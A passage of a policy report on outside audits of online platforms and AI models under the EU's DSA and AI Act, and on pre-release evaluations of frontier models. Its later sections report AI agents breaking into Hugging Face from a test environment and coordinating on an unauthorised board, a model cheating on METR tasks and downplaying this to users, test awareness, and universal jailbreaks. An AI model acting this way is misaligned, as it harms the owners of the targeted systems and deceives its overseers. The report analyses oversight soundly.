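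The auditors were most cautious about algorithms. In its YouTube audit, EY gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte used similar disclaimers. EY did compare YouTube's code and documentation with what the company had published about its recommendations. In the second round, no auditor reached a negative conclusion on the two articles on recommender systems. But those articles mainly concern disclosure and user choice, and a platform can describe its algorithm accurately and offer an alternative while the algorithm still promotes harmful material.

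### What the Commission found on the same obligations

The Commission applies the same law to the same platforms, so its findings can be used to check the auditors' conclusions. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) covers three breaches: X's paid "verified" badge deceived users, its advertising archive was neither properly searchable nor reliable, and it obstructed researchers' access to public data. In 2025 the Commission also announced preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta, which the companies could still contest.

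| Platform | Commission's findings | Auditor's conclusion on the same duties |
|---|---|---|
| X | Final decision, December 2025: deceptive badge, advertising archive, researchers' access | BDO, September 2025: none |
| TikTok | Preliminary, May and October 2025: advertising archive, researchers' access | KPMG, first round: none |
| Facebook | Preliminary, October 2025: researchers' access, reporting of illegal content, users' appeals | EY, first round: none on researchers' access or on key duties for reporting and appeals |

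In these cases the auditors did not contradict the Commission, because they declined to give an opinion on the obligations concerned. EY gave no opinion on 14 obligations at Facebook, KPMG on six at TikTok, and BDO on ten at X. BDO stated that its overall opinion on X would otherwise have been "positive with comments". KPMG reports that, because of the number of investigations, X received a negative overall opinion and Facebook and Instagram received none.

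BDO explained that it had not obtained enough documentation of the Commission's reasons and criteria to identify all the risks and design its tests. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition to which BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong, had recommended that auditors give no conclusion in many cases where a matter was under investigation. The argument has some basis in the rules, which require a high level of confidence and allow an auditor to explain why it could not reach that level. Albert points out that an auditor may also fear legal claims if the Commission later disagrees.

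Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 exempts a duty from audit because the Commission is investigating it. EY acknowledged that Facebook had cooperated fully, so the company had not withheld the evidence. In Holznagel's view, an investigation should raise the kind of doubt that obliges an auditor to test more. This seems the better argument for duties that an auditor can check directly. For example, BDO did not need the Commission's files to test whether the search in X's advertisement archive worked.

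FTI had shown that an auditor could reach conclusions during a Commission investigation. In the first round, it was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. It found, for example, that X treated its policy of leaving some borderline posts up but limiting their reach only as a safeguard, and did not assess whether the policy might itself create risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then hired BDO for the next audit.

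Of the 19 companies and services in the first round, only X and the marketplace AliExpress changed auditors. X moved to a firm whose industry group had already announced that it would avoid the disputed questions, so X could predict what its new auditor would do, like an issuer shopping for a bond rating. X may have had other reasons for the change. The Commission's decision to fine X did not show whether FTI had judged X's systemic-risk duties correctly, because the Commission was still investigating them at the time.

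X also relied on an independent audit's conclusions to defend its advertising archive. The Commission still found a breach, so a favourable audit does not prevent such a finding.

### Why the largest accounting firms dominate

Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* reports that many of the large firms already had relationships with the platforms they audited. Under the European Commission's rules, a firm that has audited a company's accounts may also carry out its DSA audit. But even a limited outside test of a company's content moderation, if the company ordered it for internal purposes, can disqualify the tester for a year. This prevents auditors from checking their own work, but it can exclude both the specialists who know a platform best and large firms that have advised on DSA compliance.

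The breadth of the audit also favours large audit firms, because one report has to cover dozens of duties, from child safety to the verification of online traders. But a small specialist could contribute without taking on the whole audit, since the rules let a company hire several auditors or a consortium and let an auditor subcontract.

Members of one industry group carry out most of the audits, so the group's advice on investigations left the same gaps at several platforms. The DSA also created no equivalent of the PCAOB, the American board that inspects the auditors of listed companies, so nobody routinely checks whether the auditors' evidence supports their conclusions. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found wide variation in how the auditors of eight platforms documented even the simple duty to let users label their posts as advertising.

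Wikipedia's experience suggests that a smaller audit firm can be strict without immediately losing its client. Holistic AI reached no negative conclusions about Wikipedia in the first round, but in the second it had the highest share of negative conclusions of any auditor. That share may be inflated, because Holistic AI gave one conclusion per article of the DSA and KPMG counted it for every obligation within that article.

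### The case for the audits

Despite these gaps, the audits have made public much that platforms had not disclosed. Nearly every large platform in the EU has had to publish at least one failure, whereas New York's employers published almost only favourable results. The reports also reveal internal standards, such as Facebook's threshold of seven infringements, that regulators and campaigners can now challenge.

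FTI's first report on X shows what a more inquisitive auditor can find. X had told FTI that its tool for reporting illegal content was available only in the EU, but tests showed that it worked worldwide. FTI found that X appeared to treat accounts with many followers or a "verified" badge differently from others when enforcing its rules. It also disclosed that it could not gather enough evidence to judge whether X handled reports of illegal content promptly and fairly.

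The audits could also give the Commission earlier evidence, since its decision against X came almost two years after it opened proceedings. However, the Commission sent X its preliminary findings on 12 July 2024, more than six weeks before FTI finished the first audit. A yearly audit is more likely to help with the many duties the Commission has no time to investigate, and the auditors did reach conclusions on those.

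### Chatbots and AI search

None of the 23 services with a published audit in the 2025 round was a stand-alone AI chatbot, and the two search engines among them were Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. An audit of a designated service can still cover a chatbot inside it. The European Commission's rules mention chat functions built on large language models. Under these rules, auditors assess the company's controls first, then choose further tests based on how robust those controls are. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines advise platforms not to switch on chatbots automatically for children. KPMG expects auditors to use these guidelines as their main benchmark for the protection of minors from the 2025/26 round onwards.

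The Commission would have to designate a separate chatbot as a very large platform or search engine to bring it under Article 37. The duties would start four months after the Commission notified the company, and the first audit report would be due within a year of the duties starting. Publication could take up to three more months, so the public might wait 19 months after the designation to read the first audit. By then, a developer that released a new model every two months would have replaced the original nine times. The designation would cover the service that people use, while the EU's AI Act has separate rules for the model behind it.

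## Third-party assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks of their use, and general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, according to their capabilities. A high-risk system must pass a check before sale, but in most cases the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, does this check itself. The Act does not require outside audits of general-purpose models, but developers who sign a voluntary code promise to arrange outside evaluations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce its power to evaluate models itself.

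### Which systems need an outside assessor

The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of high-risk AI, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps a bank decide on loans. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI* includes the legal definition of this assessment as the process of demonstrating whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. These requirements include risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

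A provider that assesses its own system uses a procedure called internal control, which is not an audit because nobody from outside takes part. The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation, often a private testing company, that a member state has authorised for the job. The European Commission's *Article 43* divides high-risk systems into three groups:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
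|---|---|
| Systems used in critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, or justice and elections | The provider |
| Biometric systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has fully applied official standards; otherwise a notified body |
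| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and some other regulated products | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

The EU AI Act lets vendors of hiring software judge for themselves whether they have met its requirements. New York City requires an outside audit of such software, but the audit covers only bias by sex and race, while the EU's requirements are much broader.

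Providers of biometric systems must have them assessed by an outside body because official standards do not yet exist. Once the standards exist, a provider that follows them in full can assess itself, so finishing the standards is likely to reduce the number of audits. Similarly, if product law lets a manufacturer that follows official standards skip assessment by a notified body, the manufacturer can still skip it after adding AI, provided it also follows standards that cover all the AI requirements.

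According to the Act's preamble, outside assessors have a limited role because they lack experience with this kind of risk. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the first group, but it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A shortage of assessors therefore counts as a reason not to require more outside assessments, but few companies will train to do them unless they are required.

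Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, cite legal scholar Lilian Edwards's argument that self-assessment before sale and monitoring afterwards do not provide enough oversight. They also object that the AI Act gives independent researchers no access to high-risk systems, while the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to platforms' data. They count an auditor as a third party only if it has no contract with the developer, which would exclude most notified bodies.

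### Who designates, chooses and pays the notified body

Each member state has a notifying authority that assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies, according to the Future of Life Institute. This is a form of accreditation. A notified body must be independent of the provider it assesses and may not sell that provider consultancy that could compromise the body's judgement. But the provider pays for the assessment and can choose any notified body, in any member state, that is designated for its kind of system. The provider can therefore look for a lenient one, much as a bond issuer can shop for a rating. If the police, immigration authorities or an EU institution will use a biometric system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

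The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, created another exception. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces much of the Act, supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into the largest online platforms. If one of these systems needs outside assessment, the Commission assigns a notified body to act on its behalf. The provider pays the body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the assignment at once if the body performs badly. This resembles Gujarat's reformed scheme, in which factories pay for an auditor they did not choose. The exception will apply mainly to biometric systems, because the AI Office does not supervise most AI in regulated products.

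A notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documents, and can run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. If the body refuses a certificate, the provider cannot legally sell the system, which is a stronger consequence than a negative opinion has under the Digital Services Act. Certificates last up to four years for biometric systems and up to five for regulated products.

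A certified system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count, including those that result from the system learning after sale. A provider that updates its software every few weeks therefore has good reason to describe future changes broadly, and the notified body has to decide how much change it can approve before seeing the result.

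### More than six years from proposal to application

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act and a year later for AI in regulated products. Parliament approved a deferral on 16 June 2026, and the Council of member states on 29 June. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline.

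| | Uses listed in the Act, including biometrics | AI in regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Original date | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| New date | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Delay | 16 months | 12 months |
| Time from entry into force | 3 years 4 months | 4 years |
| Time from proposal | 6 years 7 months | 7 years 3 months |

The 79 months from the proposal to the first of the new dates consist of 39 months of lawmaking, 24 months of planned preparation and 16 months of deferral. Set-up would have been slow even without the deferral. With it, set-up will take about three and a half years from the law's final signature in June 2024, compared with 22 months for the first audit of X under the Digital Services Act. A notified body could issue its first certificate earlier, since providers need one before the rules start to apply to them.

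The European Parliament and Council attributed the deferral mainly to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes the delay in standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver technical standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and the rest were still in development.

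National governments were late too. They had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries were also behind in appointing the notifying authorities that approve assessors of medical AI. A country without a notifying authority cannot designate a notified body. To ease the shortage, the amendment lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices assess the AI in them, if they meet certain conditions. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

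A shortage of assessors is a reason to postpone the rules for biometric systems and some products, but not those for hiring or credit software, whose providers need no outside assessor. The argument for delaying the rules for that software depends mostly on the missing standards. A provider can comply without official standards, but it has to work out for itself what "accuracy" or "human oversight" means in practice, and may spend money on an approach that the standards later contradict.

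In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about the delay, given how quickly AI was changing, and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for some duties. The delay also gives companies 16 more months to launch hiring or biometric systems that may never need an assessment, because the high-risk rules do not apply to a design already on the market when they start, unless its provider later changes it significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends in August 2030. Frequent updates could end the exemption for many AI products, but the exemption also gives providers a reason to leave old designs unchanged.

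### Breast implants and the duties of a notified body

Notified bodies have assessed medical devices since the 1990s. Their best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland was its notified body. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants.

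A German patient sued TÜV, arguing that invoices and delivery notes would have revealed what PIP was putting in the implants. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. The bodies had to take all necessary steps only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's highest civil court then rejected the patient's claim, but a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021.

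PIP had chosen and paid its assessor, but the assessor's narrow duties also mattered. A notified body with no financial tie to PIP could have made the same announced visits and seen the same prepared premises. An AI provider could also show its assessor a well-documented version of a system and sell a different one. To compare the two, the assessor would have to test the version on sale.

The stricter medical device regulation that the EU adopted in 2017 requires notified bodies to audit manufacturers at least once a year and to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The AI Act requires "periodic" audits and lets notified bodies run additional tests during them, but it sets no interval and does not require unannounced visits. A medical device that contains AI therefore gets stricter checks than a stand-alone biometric system, because it falls under the medical device rules.

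The stricter rules also created a queue. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the 2017 regulation, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Certificates usually took 13 to 18 months to obtain, according to Commission figures from that period. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline for older devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, partly because notified bodies did not have enough capacity.

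AI assessments may be quicker, since medical device certification also involves clinical evidence. But the AI rules for medical devices are due to start in August 2028, between those two deadlines, and many of the same organisations will do both kinds of assessment. If assessing a biometric system took 13 to 18 months and its developer released a new version every two months, six to nine new versions would appear before the certificate was issued.

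### What the Code of Practice asks of AI developers

Developers of general-purpose models had rules to follow much sooner. The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, less than a year after the Act entered into force. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

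The Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them but lets them choose internal or outside testing. Under the Code, a signatory promises to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model for systemic risk as well as testing it internally. There are two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already assessed. The developer must show, among other things, that the new model does no better on relevant tests of dangerous capabilities, and that no known change is likely to have increased the risk.
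- The developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, but could not find any. It must then take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception spares developers from repeating the assessment for every minor update. However, the developer itself makes the comparison that determines whether an outsider will test the model. The second prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking a release, but it also makes the commitment weakest for new kinds of risk, which few outsiders know how to test.

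The developer chooses the evaluators, who must have relevant expertise and adequate information security but need no accreditation. The Code provides no public money for their work, so the developer or the evaluators' own funders must pay for it. An outside evaluation under the Code is therefore closer to a commissioned audit than to an inspection, although it helps the developer meet a legal duty.

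Developers that sign the Code can use it to demonstrate that they meet their duties under the Act, while others must show compliance by some other adequate means. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. However, the European Parliament and Council state that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so a signatory that follows the Code may still have to defend its compliance. Only official standards give that presumption, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any standards on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research.

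### The Commission's power to evaluate models

*Article 92* lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model without relying on evaluators chosen by the developer. The Office can do this when the information it has obtained from the developer is not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult the board of national representatives. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

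Evaluators can get much deeper access to a model than customers have. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission may demand the source code, the model's weights (the numerical values it learned in training) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests and prepare its next model for them.

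When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI providers, including the developer's competitors, over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but cannot choose one. Because the Commission appoints and pays the experts and can enforce access, this arrangement would score 3 out of 3 for control of the auditor on the scale proposed by Ghanem and Al-Bander. A notified body hired by the provider would score 2. But many of the people who know how to test the newest models have recently worked for the companies that make them. Applying the rule on contracts strictly would exclude these people, but applying it loosely would weaken the Commission's main advantage over the Code.

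Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on developers took effect. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious harm and initial evidence of a breach. The detailed rules for evaluations took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

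In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

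The AI Office began by sending developers formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Office could begin an evaluation if the answers are not enough to judge whether a developer complies. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The unit can hire experts, but a team of that size is unlikely to examine every new version from every developer in depth.

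### A late requirement or an early code

The Code could arrive quickly because it did not need official standards or designated assessors. Signatories could start looking for evaluators as soon as they signed. Its commitments are also timed to model releases, so an outside evaluation can inform the decision to launch. A certificate that takes more than a year to obtain would be of little use for a model that its developer plans to replace within months.

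A system that needs a notified body's certificate cannot go on sale without one, whereas a developer that gets a worrying report from an outside evaluator under the Code decides for itself whether to release the model. The Commission can intervene, but only after it notices the problem and gathers evidence. A developer that declines to sign the Code, as Meta did, makes no commitment to use outside evaluators, although the law still requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks.

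How much legal force the Code gains therefore depends on whether developers expect the Commission to check. The audit requirements in Gujarat and New York had little effect where regulators did not follow up. The AI Office could avoid the same result without evaluating every model by repeating some of the outside evaluators' tests on a random selection of models, as in the Gujarat trial. Article 92 does not provide for such routine checks, but the AI Office could select models at random when it investigates systemic risks.

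Waiting for a binding requirement makes more sense for systems that change slowly and need a clear decision before sale, such as AI in a medical device. For general-purpose models, the Code already gives outside evaluators a role, and replacing it with certification would mean waiting for standards that nobody has started to write. A quicker improvement would be to let the AI Office choose the evaluators under the Code while developers pay them, as the amended Act does with notified bodies for some high-risk systems.

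## Outside tests of frontier models before release

AI companies were inviting outsiders to test their models well before the EU's Code of Practice asked them to. In a pre-release evaluation, an outside organisation tests a frontier model (a general-purpose model among the most capable available at the time) before the public can use it. METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI models can do on their own, has worked with developers to test their models since 2023. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model would deceive people or sabotage their work. Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

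### Who sets the terms

The developer chooses which outside testers to invite, when their access begins and which versions of the model they see. Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice as of December 2025 and found that developers could also substantially influence what evaluators published if the work drew on non-public information. Most outside testers had no more access than an ordinary customer. In system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, some developers mentioned outside testers without naming them. Developers also frequently updated their models without giving evaluators a chance to reassess the risks.

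Outside testing of frontier models is patchy. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations of individual models, which include OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but none of versions 5.2 to 5.5. METR ran a broader risk assessment exercise in February and March 2026, so the gap may reflect its priorities as much as OpenAI's.

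METR accepts no payment for these evaluations, so it has no fee to lose if it displeases a developer. But companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free access to their models, which it also relies on for its own research. A developer that receives a harsh report could decide not to invite METR again. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's proposed scale, an auditor needs enforceable access to score 3 out of 3 for control, and METR does not have enforceable access.

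### How outsiders tested GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family, of which Sol is the most capable model, in the summer of 2026. The published documents give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 June | Four private organisations get access to test the safeguards |
| 26 June | METR publishes its report; OpenAI releases Sol to selected partners |
| 9 July | OpenAI publishes the system card for the general release |
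| August | OpenAI publishes a document on updates to Sol and a smaller model, Luna |
| 3 September | OpenAI publishes the system card for the next model, GPT-6 Astra |

The four private organisations looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to break its safety rules on many different requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), they tested for more than a month and could see the reasoning of the automated monitor that blocks dangerous answers, which a real attacker could not see. OpenAI changed its safeguards in response as testing went on.

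METR tested Sol's capabilities under a non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) reports that it had API access to the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version. It could read Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about its risks and told METR about incidents inside the company.

METR tried to estimate Sol's "time horizon". This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

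| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR therefore depended partly on what the company it was auditing told it, as PwC did in its privacy assessments of Facebook. Readers can see where METR did so in its published account, which they cannot do with PwC's redacted reports.

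OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report before publication. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and it made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result of their review. However, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

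### A bad result does not stop a release

The UK's AISI, which reported the most worrying findings about Sol's safeguards, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits. AISI often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one that AISI reported, but released the model even though AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

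OpenAI did so because it judged that Sol was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and that wide access would help defenders. It also had other safeguards, including the power to suspend suspicious accounts. Those arguments may be right, but only OpenAI had to be convinced by them. AISI could only report its findings, whereas a notified body under the EU's AI Act can refuse a certificate.

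The testing still improved the product, because OpenAI fixed the specific weaknesses that outsiders reported. It also gave the public information that OpenAI's own tests could not. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, concluded that Sol could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. AISI found that Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5.

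Some results are hard to interpret because a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo found that Sol mentioned being tested for safe behaviour in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognised the tests less often, or recognised them without mentioning it. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught Sol's fairly obvious misbehaviour, but said that a future model that misbehaved less in tests might only have learned to hide its misbehaviour. It thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot settle this, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

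### The Hugging Face investigation

The break-in at Hugging Face started in one of OpenAI's test environments. Pre-release evaluations mostly examine the model that customers will get, so they can miss risks from the developer's own use of its models. OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without the public product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Evaluators had already seen Sol break the rules of their tasks, but this test did not exist when OpenAI released Sol.

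OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the break-in: two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on 26 August 2026. They found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated the break-in over several days on an unauthorised message board.

Goyal and colleagues report that the three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions agreed in advance. The investigators could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. California's law on frontier AI did not require the incident to be reported, because the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly.

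### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

By 2 October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some of the information they allegedly shared might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

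Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job, and had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. In the letter, the researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

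The public evidence does not settle which account is right. If Korbak's is correct, other employees may become more guarded with evaluators, who need staff to explain internal documents and incidents. If OpenAI's is correct, the company was enforcing the confidentiality that makes it willing to show outsiders sensitive material. Either way, a legal duty of disclosure would reduce the uncertainty for employees. The FTC's second order against Facebook, for example, requires the company to disclose all material facts to its assessor. OpenAI's employees had to rely on company policy and whatever the company had agreed with METR.

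### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make explicit how much outside testers could have missed, since the word "tested" alone leaves this unclear. The costs and dates are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could still miss | Cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions through an API and some internal information on one system | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
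| 2, moderate | Several months; some access to models' internal workings, internal safety documents and staff | Problems in areas not sampled, long-running concealment | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
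| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 3 and above, someone other than the auditee would have to pay for the audit. Level 4 would be strong enough to verify an agreement between rival countries.

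By these definitions, METR's evaluation of Sol was close to level 1. METR saw more than one version and some internal information, but relied on OpenAI for important parts of the evidence. The levels measure how much confidence an audit can give, so a level 1 audit can still find serious problems. AISI found jailbreaks within hours and did not need a multi-year engagement to do so.

The higher levels cover the whole company because a sound judgement about one model can give a misleading picture of the developer. A company may have internal versions with fewer safeguards, or may connect a tested model to new tools that make it more dangerous. A company-wide audit could have examined the internal testing from which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, though it might still have missed the problem.

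### How much access is enough

Developers resist giving outsiders deep access because it could expose trade secrets or private data. In an experiment on fairness, Goyal and colleagues found that extra data and computing power helped an auditor most. They also studied two tasks closer to the problems of frontier testing.

For each task they trained a "probe", a small neural network that acts as the auditor. They varied the probe's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the model it could access. At the lowest level of access, it received only the model's answer. The next level added the numerical scores or probabilities behind the answer. Further levels revealed the activity in the model's internal layers, one at a time, starting from the layer nearest the output.

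| Auditor's task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Detect whether the developer has passed off the model's response to a different input as the real one | 1,500 small classifiers | Access, especially to the early internal layers |
| Detect whether a chatbot's reply is a lie | Four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters | Access to one internal layer |

In the lie-detection task, access to more layers added little, and extra data and computing power helped modestly. When the probes were tested on kinds of lie absent from their training data, more access did not always help, but more computing power did. A developer and an auditor could therefore sometimes substitute one resource for another, for instance by agreeing on more queries instead of deeper access. That would be a poor choice for an auditor who suspects the developer of supplying false evidence.

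The researchers trained their probes with the correct answers, which a real auditor often lacks. Other methods might also do better with the same resources. But the results fit an earlier exercise they cite, in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective while a team with only API access did not.

The study did not vary access to a model's written reasoning, which METR and AISI both had for Sol. AISI's results suggest that this access matters too. Monitors that could read Sol's reasoning caught unwanted behaviour much more reliably than monitors that saw only its actions. In some cases, Sol's reasoning described its strategy as cheating, but its report to the user played this down or left it out.

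### How long a test stays useful

A model's shelf life makes the start date of a test as important as its length. Suppose a version is in use for *L* weeks and the report appears *d* weeks after its release. If the version does not change in the meantime, the share of its life for which users have a report is

share covered = (*L* − *d*) / *L*

or zero if the report appears after the version has gone. With a version in use for eight weeks and a test that takes three, the results are:

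| When testing starts | When the report appears | Time covered in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before each release | On release day | All 52 weeks |
| On the day of each release | Three weeks after release | 62.5%, or five weeks in every eight |
| Once a year, on the day of a release | Three weeks after that release | 5 weeks, or about 10% |
| Once a year, on a random day | Up to 11 weeks after the tested version's release | 1.6 weeks on average, or about 3% |

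A developer that replaces its model every eight weeks releases six or seven versions a year, and a yearly test covers only one of them. If the test starts on a random day, there is a 37.5 per cent chance that the developer will replace that version before the report appears. Quarterly tests would still miss some versions.

Testing before release gives the best coverage, but it requires a finished model. Waiting three weeks for the testers delays each release by that long, although the developer can work on the next model in the meantime. If the testers start on an unfinished version, the developer may change it before release. METR had the final version of Sol, while SecureBio tested two earlier versions and a railfree one.

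Eight weeks is a realistic interval between model releases. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 system card on 9 July 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, eight weeks later. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Some customers may keep using an older model after a new one is released, so a report on GPT-5.6 Sol could have remained relevant after September.

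METR's report appeared 13 days before the general release, in time for most users. But R&D World reports that OpenAI gave Sol to its "trusted partners" on the day the report came out, so they had no time to read it first. In August, OpenAI published a document on updates to Sol and Luna that included new tests of capabilities and safeguards. After only a few weeks, therefore, METR's findings may no longer have applied fully to the model on sale.

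### Findings that lapse

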